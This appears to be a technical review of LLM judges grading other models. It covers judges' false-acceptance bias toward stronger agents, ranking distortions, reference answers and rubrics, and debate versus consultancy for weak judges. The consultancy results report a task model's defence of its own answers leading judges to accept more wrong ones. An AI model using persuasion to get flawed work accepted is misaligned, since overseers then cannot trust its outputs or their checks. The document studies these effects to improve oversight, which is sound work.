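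When Li compared failed patches for the same issue, judges accepted those from more capable agents more often. The rank correlation between an agent's resolve rate and its false acceptance rate averaged 0.82, and the false acceptance rate was 21–26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agents were stronger. A follow-up with eight agents built on different software, OpenHands, found a correlation of 0.94, but it used the same issues and judges, so it is only partly independent.

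The labels are a possible weakness because they come from each project's tests, which sometimes reject a valid repair. If that happens more often to strong agents, some of the "false" acceptances were correct and the trend is exaggerated. Li had not yet had people review the patches. But the same pattern appears in AgentRewardBench, a human-labelled set of 1,106 recordings of agents using websites. All 15 automatic evaluators were more lenient than average towards the failures of the best of four agents, and stricter than average towards those of the worst. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and the human labels also contain errors, since two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the recordings they both labelled.

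The effect of difficulty on TNR is less settled. Li's judges accepted bad patches 38–48 points less often on issues that every other agent had solved than on issues that none had. The two Qwen3 reasoning judges also had higher TNRs on easier problems. On the web tasks, however, judges accepted more failures when other agents had succeeded. So a grader can expect stronger task models' errors to be harder to detect, but has to measure the effect of difficulty in each field.

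### JudgeBench and trained judges

Measuring TPR and TNR for every new model takes work, so many people look up a judge's score on a standard test instead. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built one such test, *JudgeBench*, from hard questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each item pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and because GPT-4o wrote both, their style is much the same. There are 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

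The judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and contradictory choices count as a failure. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. One that always followed an irrelevant preference, such as favoring the longer answer, would score about 50% if length were unrelated to correctness.

With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and DeepSeek-R1 73.1%. The highest score in the paper is 80.9%, for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. At the lowest setting it scored 70.6%, so longer reasoning helped. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and current judges would very probably beat it.

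A higher score on these pairs wouldn't show that a judge can cope with current task models, because the wrong answers all come from GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model on these questions, and all five judges they tried did worse on them. Sonnet's own drop, from 64.3% to 44.8%, was predictable because the method selects questions on which the model that wrote the answers is unsure. But Llama-3.1-70B also fell, from 52.3% to 45.2%. The new set had a larger share of knowledge questions, which may explain some of the drop. JudgeBench also can't provide a TPR or a TNR, because it records only preferences between two answers.

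Small models trained specially for judging did well on JudgeBench. A reward model (a model trained to give answers a numerical score) based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9%. The comparison favors the reward model because it scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers can't change its verdict. Even so, its score is close to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model.

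A fine-tuned judge may become less accurate as the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided task models into an older, weaker group, which solved roughly a fifth to a quarter of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They trained three models as judges with each of three common methods, using pairs of answers from the weaker group. All nine resulting judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

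The same three models also did worse on the stronger group's answers without any training as judges, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.5 points with or without training, so most of it may come from strong models' errors being harder to catch, as in the other studies, rather than from ageing.

Singh and colleagues found better evidence that training data become outdated when they trained the judges on the stronger group's answers instead. Accuracy on those answers rose in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and accuracy on the older answers changed little. Giving an old judge one further round of training on the new answers takes less compute, but it helped less. The gains for the three models were 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for training from scratch by the same method.

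Trained judges also did better on questions they had seen in training, even when the answers were new. One judge based on Mistral-24B scored 81.3% on questions from its training set and 71.1% on new ones. Anyone who tests a trained judge only on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate how well it judges answers to new questions.

### How a judge can create a gain that does not exist

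Suppose two task models are each correct on 70% of their outputs, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct outputs from both. It rejects 68% of the first model's wrong outputs but only 17% of the second's, the two rates from *Variation in Verification*. The formula for the reported pass rate then gives:

first model: 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.726

second model: 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.83 × 0.30 = 0.879

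The second model appears to be 15.3 points better, although the two are equally accurate. A larger test would make this false difference look more certain, because the error bars would shrink around the wrong numbers.

Dorner and colleagues express the error in each score as the judge bias:

judge bias = (1 − TNR) × (1 − true accuracy) − (1 − TPR) × true accuracy

The first product is the share of all outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share that it wrongly rejects. The bias is 0.096 − 0.070, or +2.6 points, for the first model and 0.249 − 0.070, or +17.9 points, for the second. The false gain comes from the difference between these biases, because a bias that was the same for every model would shift every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

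The second model's score also depends very little on its true accuracy. Its J is only 0.07, so with these error rates the judge would report a pass rate between 83% and 90% whatever the model's accuracy was. The first model could improve from 70% to 90% accuracy and still score only 84.2%, below the second model's 87.9%.

A model whose errors are harder to catch is usually also more accurate, and the judge's errors then partly cancel. Suppose the second model is really 90% accurate. Its pass rate is 89.3%, so its real lead of 20 points appears as 16.7. If the judge had caught 68% of both models' errors, the lead would have appeared as 11.6 points. The reported lead is closer to the truth only because the judge accepts a larger share of the second model's errors. A judge can therefore look trustworthy when it compares models of very different accuracy, yet report a false lead between two models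 of similar accuracy.

Li's results fit this. Across all 35 coding agents, the judges' rankings broadly matched the test-based ranking, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But developers more often want to compare a new version with the previous one, and for this comparison Li chose 20 pairs of versions in advance. The real difference was smaller than five points in half of the pairs. The judges' estimates of the difference were off by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 in the worst case, and they overstated the newer version's advantage by an average of 2.8 points.

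Three judges and 20 pairs gave 60 decisions. In eight of them, the judge's scores showed a statistically clear improvement that the tests did not confirm, and in three, the tests showed an improvement that the judge's scores did not. For example, a change of settings and surrounding software for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the test-based success rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's scores showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6.

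Not all 11 disagreements were serious. No judge scored a clear improvement as a clear decline, and six of the eight unconfirmed improvements were still positive in the tests. In Li's simulations, a judge whose errors did not depend on the agent would have disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of cases. The judges' tendency to favour newer versions is more worrying than the number of disagreements, because a team that relies on such a judge will tend to be too confident about its upgrades.

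### How a ranking can come out backwards

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can also rank models in exactly the wrong order. For example, a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and its answers serve as the key. Two stronger task models get those same 80 questions right. Model A also gets 5 of the other 20 right, for a true score of 85, and model B gets 10 of them right, for a true score of 90.

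| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and matches the key | 80 | 80 |
| Right, but the key is wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong, and matches the key | 15 | 10 |
| True score | 85 | 90 |
| Score according to the judge | 95 | 90 |

A model loses a point when it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong, and gains one when it makes the same mistake as the judge, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. A perfect model would score 80, the lowest of all, and a copy of the judge would score 100. The judge's true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers it rejects, is zero because it accepts every wrong answer that either model gives.

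The proof makes two strong assumptions, that each question has only two possible answers and that the better models get everything right that the judge does. With more options, two models can give different wrong answers, and the reversal is only partial. Dorner and colleagues show this with MMLU, which has four options per question. They used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which is right on 79% of the questions, to score the ten models then at the top of one leaderboard. The order changed a great deal but did not reverse. An ordinary judge that reads the reasoning can also do better than one that only compares final answers. But the judges in *Variation in Verification* sometimes behaved very much like an answer key, and the example is close to what happens in those cases.

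The judge's mistakes distort the ranking because they correlate with those of the task models. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that gave the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly, although it was much less accurate than Llama-3-70B. Random mistakes affect every model at about the same rate, so they shrink the differences between scores without changing the order, and a large enough test can still detect those differences.

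Two benchmarks report that judge errors hardly affect their rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering many countries, randomly flipped the judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, and the resulting rankings had average correlations of 0.933 to 0.975 with the original. But random flips don't favour any model, so, as *XL-SafetyBench* notes, the result does not rule out systematic bias. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, has more direct evidence. After people corrected the errors they had found in the judge's verdicts on five models, no model moved by more than one place and the leader stayed first. That is reassuring for those five models, but even a one-place move matters to someone choosing between two models ranked next to each other.

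Ranking the same models with a second judge is a simple way to see whether the ranking depends on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini judge and a Claude Sonnet judge agreed on the broad order of models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, but they put roughly 18–29% of model pairs in opposite orders. The exact share is uncertain because some answers were cut short. If those pairs have a true order, at least one judge was wrong about each of them.

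Sometimes the judge and the reference labels measure different things. Li found that one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. Whether that is an error depends on whether the company running the service cares about the habit.

### Why high agreement does not protect a ranking

A judge can have a high rate of agreement with experts and still produce misleading rankings. The agreement rate doesn't show which way the judge's mistakes go, so if the rate is r, the judge's bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction.

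When two models are compared, a judge's errors can raise one model's score and lower the other's. Suppose the judge agrees with the correct verdict on 85% of each model's answers, and the models' true accuracies are 60% and 85%. If all the errors on the first model are false acceptances, its score rises to 75%. If all the errors on the second are false rejections, its score falls to 70%. The second model then scores 5 points lower than the first, although its true accuracy is 25 points higher.

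A judge with agreement rate r on both models can overstate the weaker model's score by up to 1 − r and understate the stronger model's by the same amount. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when the true difference is larger than 2(1 − r). This threshold is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement, the figure Dorner and colleagues cite for judges on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, and 10 points at 95%. Leading models often differ by only two or three points, and guaranteeing the order of two models that are two points apart would take agreement above 99% on both.

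This is a worst case. The real threshold is usually far lower, because most judges lean the same way on every model and much of the bias cancels. A grader can't work out from agreement how much cancels, but can estimate it from each model's TPR and TNR, within their margins of error. In the yes-or-no example, agreement is 80% for both models, but J is −0.06 for model A and −0.11 for model B, so the judge does worse than random guessing on both.

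## Giving the judge a reference answer or a rubric

Many of the errors described so far arise because the judge has to work out the right answer itself. If a correct answer is already available, the judge's prompt can include it as a reference. The judge then only has to compare two answers, which usually takes less skill than solving the task.

An accounting question from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reference answer helps the judge. Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to show the effect on the 2023 accounts. Without a reference, the judge has to know that the lease cost can be spread evenly over the term, then calculate the yearly cost ($21,000 / 2 = $10,500), the share for nine months ($7,875) and the part not yet paid ($7,875 − $3,000 = $4,875). With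 the reference, it can look for $7,875 and $4,875. A reference shortens the check much as a certificate does, but the judge has to trust that the reference is correct.

A rubric splits the verdict into smaller judgments. For the lease, it might give one point for spreading the cost evenly, one for the expense and one for the unpaid part, and a program would add up the points. How much work is left for the judge depends on the wording of each line. "Calculates the expense correctly" still requires the judge to solve the problem, while "gives an expense of $7,875" includes part of the reference answer.

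### What a correct reference changes

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps judges that can't answer the question themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses that received no clear verdict. Five of the models also served as judges, so the researchers could tell from the human marks which questions each judge could answer.

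The study reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for the matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the judge agreed with the expert labels 81% of the time. A judge that accepted 75% of outputs at random would agree with them 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30), so kappa is (0.81 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.53.

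These are the kappas for pass-or-fail verdicts on questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly:

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges had answered incorrectly, their verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. On questions they had answered correctly, kappa was 0.23 to 0.61 without a reference and 0.43 to 0.73 with the expert's reference. The reference helped most on the questions the judges had answered incorrectly. Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references could judge the same responses better than the much larger GPT-4o without them.

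The margins of error are up to 0.14 either way, but the gains in the last column are much larger. A more serious limitation is that the human markers also had the expert's reference. If the reference left out an acceptable answer, the markers and the judge might both have rejected that answer, and this would have counted as agreement.

### An exam graded by cheap and expensive judges

If a reference makes up for the judge's lack of skill, a cheap judge should grade about as well as an expensive one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this with 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, read the published exam documents once and extracted each question with its official answer and scoring criteria, where available. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at low, medium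 and high reasoning effort, which produced six sets of answers. Lin added the official answers and an empty answer sheet to these.

The same six configurations graded all eight sets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts. As a check, six frontier configurations (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each at three levels of effort) graded every set once.

Lin's main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It divides the variance of the scores into three parts and reports the share that comes from the answers:

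ICC = σ²(answer) / (σ²(answer) + σ²(judge) + σ²(residual))

The judge term covers differences in how generous the judges are overall. The residual covers everything else, such as one judge scoring a particular answer higher than the other judges do. An ICC of one means the judges are interchangeable, and an ICC near zero means the score gives almost no information about the answer.

When Lin averaged each judge's three gradings, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, differences between judges explained 0.2%, and the residual was 4.3%. For a single grading, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.922. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's marks for its own answers from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but changed the marks a judge gave by at most 0.006. The frontier judges' scores differed from the cheap judges' average by 0.030 to 0.039, about as much as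 the cheap judges differed from one another.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six cheap judges grade the same answers again.

| What the judge had besides the question | ICC | Change in average score | Typical spread between the six models' scores, compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
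| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria did not measurably change reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and more generous, and extra reasoning effort began to help them. The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer on its own. A mathematics question and a civics question kept their full spread without the official answer, while questions that could only be checked against it kept 30–36% of theirs.

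The last column is a median over five questions, the only ones of the 12 on which the models' scores differed much. The result is believable because it agrees with Krumdick and colleagues, but five questions are too few to show that scoring criteria are generally redundant.

No human graded any of the answers, and a high ICC doesn't show that the scores are right. If every judge gave every answer 20 points too many, the ICC would be the same. Lin's evidence of accuracy is that the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks and the empty sheet always scored zero, but both are easy cases. An official answer matches the reference word for word, so the test doesn't show how the judges would score a correct answer in different words, or an answer that is almost right.

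The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. It was only 0.466 on the six questions whose sources published at most a reference answer, although judges disagreed about the same answer by about as much as they did on questions with detailed rubrics. The ICC was low because the six models' answers all received nearly the same mark, so differences between answers could explain little of the variance. An ICC from one set of tasks is a poor guide to how well judges will agree on another.

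Sixteen of the 24 questions had official answers. The other eight were essays and translations, which are closer to most open-ended work. On the essays, the six models' scores were within 0.04 of each other whatever guidance the judges had. Without human graders, we can't know whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

The capability gap was also small or absent. The cheap judges graded answers written by the same two cheap models, and no frontier model wrote any answers. Lin's results are good evidence that an expensive judge adds little when the prompt contains the official answer, but much weaker evidence that a cheap judge can grade a far stronger model.

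### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference can be correct and still lead the judge to reject correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied short factual questions, for which datasets usually list a few accepted answers. A program that required an exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers in a test set but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and others were missing from the list or contradicted a reference that was partly wrong.

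A language model handles paraphrases better, but it can still reject a correct answer that the list leaves out. Of 624 answers, a judge that saw only the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. Feng and colleagues also checked the labels of EVOUNA, a public dataset of graded answers that uses references of this kind. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

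Their remedy is to accept an answer that matches the reference and otherwise consult facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the answer under review can't influence which evidence the judge sees. In a test on new answers, the best judge that saw only the references had a false rejection rate of about 20% and a false acceptance rate of about 3%. With retrieved facts, the rates were about 8% and 7%. For a task model with a true accuracy of 90%, the estimated accuracy would be roughly 72% with the reference-only judge and roughly 83% with retrieved facts. The method is a clear improvement for facts that an encyclopedia covers, but it wouldn't help with a new design or an unpublished calculation.

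### When the judge ignores the reference

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones on four sets of factual questions and told 13 judges to grade answers by whether they agreed with the reference. A judge following this instruction would accept answers matching the wrong reference and reject correct ones.

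Many judges failed to do this. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at this task from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Size alone did not help, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning before the verdict seems to have helped more. Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version's fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

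The cause appears to be a conflict between the false reference and what the judge learned in training. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, accuracy hardly changed.

Random replacement is an extreme test, because it can pair a question about a goalkeeper with the name of someone who never played football. When the false reference was plausible, the drops were usually much smaller. Graders usually supply a reference because the judge may be wrong, for example about a fact that changed after its training. So although rejecting an absurd reference might seem sensible, a judge that overrules a correct one will reject up-to-date answers, and the score will depend on the judge's own knowledge. A grader can test for this with little effort by finding questions the judge gets wrong by itself, giving it answers that match the reference, and counting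 how many it rejects.

### A legal exam that the judge passed and the committee failed

When an answer is long, a judge can have the right reference and still fail to notice that the answer departs from it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, discusses an example from Poland, originally studied in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025).

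Karp and colleagues had three models take the written exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a set of facts, and the official examining committee graded it. They also had GPT-4o grade the judgments. Its prompt contained eight criteria taken from the committee's documents, with the maximum points for each, and a 12-point answer key with the relevant articles of law.

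| Author of the judgment | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee's points for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's points for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, and the committee would have disqualified all three judgments for fundamental errors whatever their scores. The committee scored the best and worst judgments 29 points apart, but GPT-4o scored them five points apart. GPT-4o also ranked Claude 4 Sonnet above GPT-4.1. On language and style, its scores for the two stronger models were within a point of the committee's.

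The answer key covered at least one of the errors that GPT-4o missed. Karp and colleagues report that all three judgments named a panel of three members, although the case called for only one. The key included the rule that allows a single-member panel. GPT-4o's comments on structure were about headings, numbering and the order of sections.

Three judgments and one judge from 2024 are very little evidence. The committee also knew that models had written the texts, but bias against AI is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 to 77 points, since the committee identified specific errors, including citations of nonexistent articles.

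The rubric's design probably contributed. It used a single score from 0 to 30 for the use of legal provisions, didn't tie those points to entries in the key, and had no rule that a fundamental error fails the whole judgment. Nagl recommends writing such rules in advance, along with yes-or-no criteria for each step of the expected solution, but notes that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors in the Polish exam.

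Other legal studies in the survey suggest that criteria matter more for long answers than they did in Lin's experiment. On German law exams, a grading scheme, which specifies how much each part of an answer is worth, raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and giving it both helped most. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with human graders.

A sample solution also follows only one line of argument. German law forbids examiners to mark a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong just because it reaches a different result. In one study of German case solutions, one of the main reasons the judge and the human graders disagreed was that some solutions reached their results by a different route from the sample. For tasks with several good solutions, Nagl therefore suggests giving credit for arguments instead of bare results, writing separate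 criteria for each known alternative, and having a person review answers that fit none of them.

### Who writes the reference

The most reliable references come from experts and take a lot of time to write. The finance questions took about an hour each to write and check, including the reference, and one set of legal tasks in Nagl's survey took about three expert hours per task, including the rubric. The same reference can be used to grade any number of answers, so the time is easier to justify for a benchmark used to grade hundreds of models than for tasks that a team uses once.

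Having a model draft the reference and an expert check it is a good compromise. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers as references, compared with 0.69 with references written by people and 0.46 with no reference. The check is essential because, of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

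A wrong reference can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to contain mistakes, kappa fell to 0.21, mostly because the judges rejected correct responses. References from unrelated questions did not do this harm, and kappa was 0.50. Wrong references are dangerous when they look right, and a fairly capable model tends to produce that kind when it fails.

When no better reference exists, the judge can answer the question itself before grading and use that answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei et al., 2025) tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks. With ordinary step-by-step judging, whether a judge could answer a question correlated only weakly with whether it judged the answer correctly. When the judge had its own answer as a reference, this correlation rose by about 0.35 on average.

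This makes it easier to choose a judge, because the best solver is then more likely to be the best judge. It doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. Their judges were also mostly stronger than the models they judged. A weak judge on hard tasks is likely to fall below the threshold, and it may then reject correct work for disagreeing with its own wrong answer.

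References written by a weak model also distort scores the same way as the earlier answer key made from a judge's own answers. On open-ended tasks, two wrong answers seldom match, so a model usually can't score much higher than the share of references that are right. If only 60 of 100 references are right, two task models that solve all 60 of those tasks can both score 60%, even if their true accuracies are 70% and 90%. A stronger judge wouldn't help unless it ignored the references.

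For some tasks, nobody can write a correct answer, but an expert may be able to list conditions that any good answer must meet. For example, no one can write down the best plan for shortening a hospital's waiting times, but an expert can say that it must stay within the budget and keep the night shifts staffed. A judge can check those conditions. The grader should report the result as the share of known conditions met, because a plan could meet all of them and still fail.

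If the grader only needs to rank answers, comparing them directly may work better than using a rubric. Nagl describes a study in which practising attorneys, who had no reference answer, graded legal work written at three levels of quality. Their direct comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had only 0.15. GPT-5.4, judging without a reference, also did better with comparisons (0.38) than with a rubric (0.20), but it mostly could not recognize the better answer. The researchers had created the three levels by prompting a model, which may have made the differences easier to see than in real work.

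## Giving the judge a critic's objections

When there is no reference answer, a strong model can help a weak judge by looking for mistakes. The judge may be able to confirm a flaw that it would not have found on its own. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that must meet many requirements about speakers and rooms. If a schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, a judge that checks 20 of them at random has a 10% chance of noticing. If a critic names the two talks that clash, the judge only has to compare two entries.

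Elasky and colleagues describe a real case from competitive programming. The task was to build a tree (a branching network of nodes) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The task model's program accepted some impossible totals. The judge traced the program through the problem's examples, found nothing wrong and accepted it. After a critic pointed out that the total for n nodes is at least 2n − 1, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it.

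### The judge alone, consultancy and debate

In the simplest protocol, the judge works alone and sees only the problem and the answer.

Consultancy adds one or more speeches in which the task model argues for the answer it has written. The judge reads these before deciding and, in some versions, can also ask questions. The speeches may help the judge understand a difficult correct answer, but they can also make a wrong one more convincing.

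In proposer-critic debate, the task model (the proposer) writes an answer, and a critic reads it and states whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange speeches, and the judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was another copy of the task model with different instructions. In each of the two rounds of speeches, both sides wrote without seeing the other's new speech.

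Many older experiments assigned sides, so one debater had to defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. This suits grading because a critic that must always object will invent flaws in correct answers. It also makes the comparison with consultancy fairer. Zhang and colleagues note that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, but in practice a task model defends the answer it chose.

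### Results for five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the solution. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic couldn't help merely by revealing information that the judge lacked.

Their main measure is macro-F1. For each of the two classes, correct and wrong answers, F1 is

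F1 = 2 × answers rightly put in the class / (answers put in the class + answers that belong in it)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, F1 is 2 × 63/(75 + 70) = 0.87 for correct answers and 2 × 18/(25 + 30) = 0.65 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.76. A judge that accepted everything would score 0.41.

| Task model and critic | Judge | Tasks | Solve rates (task model, judge) | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points |
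|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0 |

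Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairs and had no measurable effect in the other two, where the data rule out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. The capability gap doesn't explain the difference, because it was nearly the same in the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair.

The gains came mostly from rejecting more wrong answers. The published error counts imply that TNR rose from about 39% to 67% for the first Qwen pair, from 51% to 78% for Gemini and from 30% to 53% for Opus, while TPR rose by less than three points.

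When Opus 4.5 judged alone, it rejected about 35% of correct answers and accepted about 41% of wrong ones. Given the task model's defence of its answer, it rejected 4% of correct answers but accepted 70% of wrong ones. With a critic taking part, it rejected 1% of correct answers and accepted 47% of wrong ones. The defence helped the judge recognize correct solutions to puzzles it usually couldn't solve, but also led it to accept more wrong ones, and the critic reversed much of that increase.

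Macro-F1 can penalize a judge simply for accepting more answers. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of all answers at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more, so part of debate's lead could have come from the measure itself. To address this, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, recalculated the gains in balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem. The gains were 14.3, 14.0 and 13.1 points for the three successful pairs, almost the same as in macro-F1.

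More seriously, consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat. A grader who doesn't trust the task model's defence can leave it out and use the judge alone. The same post adds three pairs of models judging mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. But for gpt-oss, macro-F1 was 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate and 0.750 with the judge alone, so debate only undid the harm the defence had caused. The main results still hold when the baseline is the judge alone. On code and puzzles, one critique raised macro-F1 over that baseline by 14 to 19 points in the three successful pairs.

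### One critique is usually enough

Most of the debate was unnecessary. In the three successful pairs, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. For the first Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues estimate that judging an answer costs 1.6 cents with the judge alone, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate, not counting the cost of generating the answer.

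Rebuttals may matter more when the judge's verdicts are used to select answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) had weak judges score many answers to each of 28 questions and measured how often the highest-scoring ones were correct. Adding a critic generally helped. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming tasks and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. With so few questions, these results justify testing rebuttals but not using them by default.

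A critique can also improve a judge's score more than switching to a stronger judge does. On code, Qwen3.5-35B had a macro-F1 of 0.661 when judging alone and 0.846 with one critique. Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, scored 0.801 alone and 0.847 with a critique. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points with the weaker judge to 3.3 with the stronger one, which needed less help.

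The judge's instructions also affect the results. Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler prompt that left out the warnings to be sceptical and construct independent tests. Qwen3.5-35B did better alone with this prompt, apparently because the original had led it to report bugs that didn't exist. Debate's lead over consultancy fell to 7.3 points, which is the safer estimate for this pair. But gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, so a prompt that suits one judge may not suit another.

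### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of merely repeating it. Their error counts give the following approximate values of Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1):

| Task model and critic / judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique |
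|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was far better than the judge, and the critique brought the judge to about the critic's level. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, so the critique didn't help. The task model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone doesn't ensure that a critique will help.

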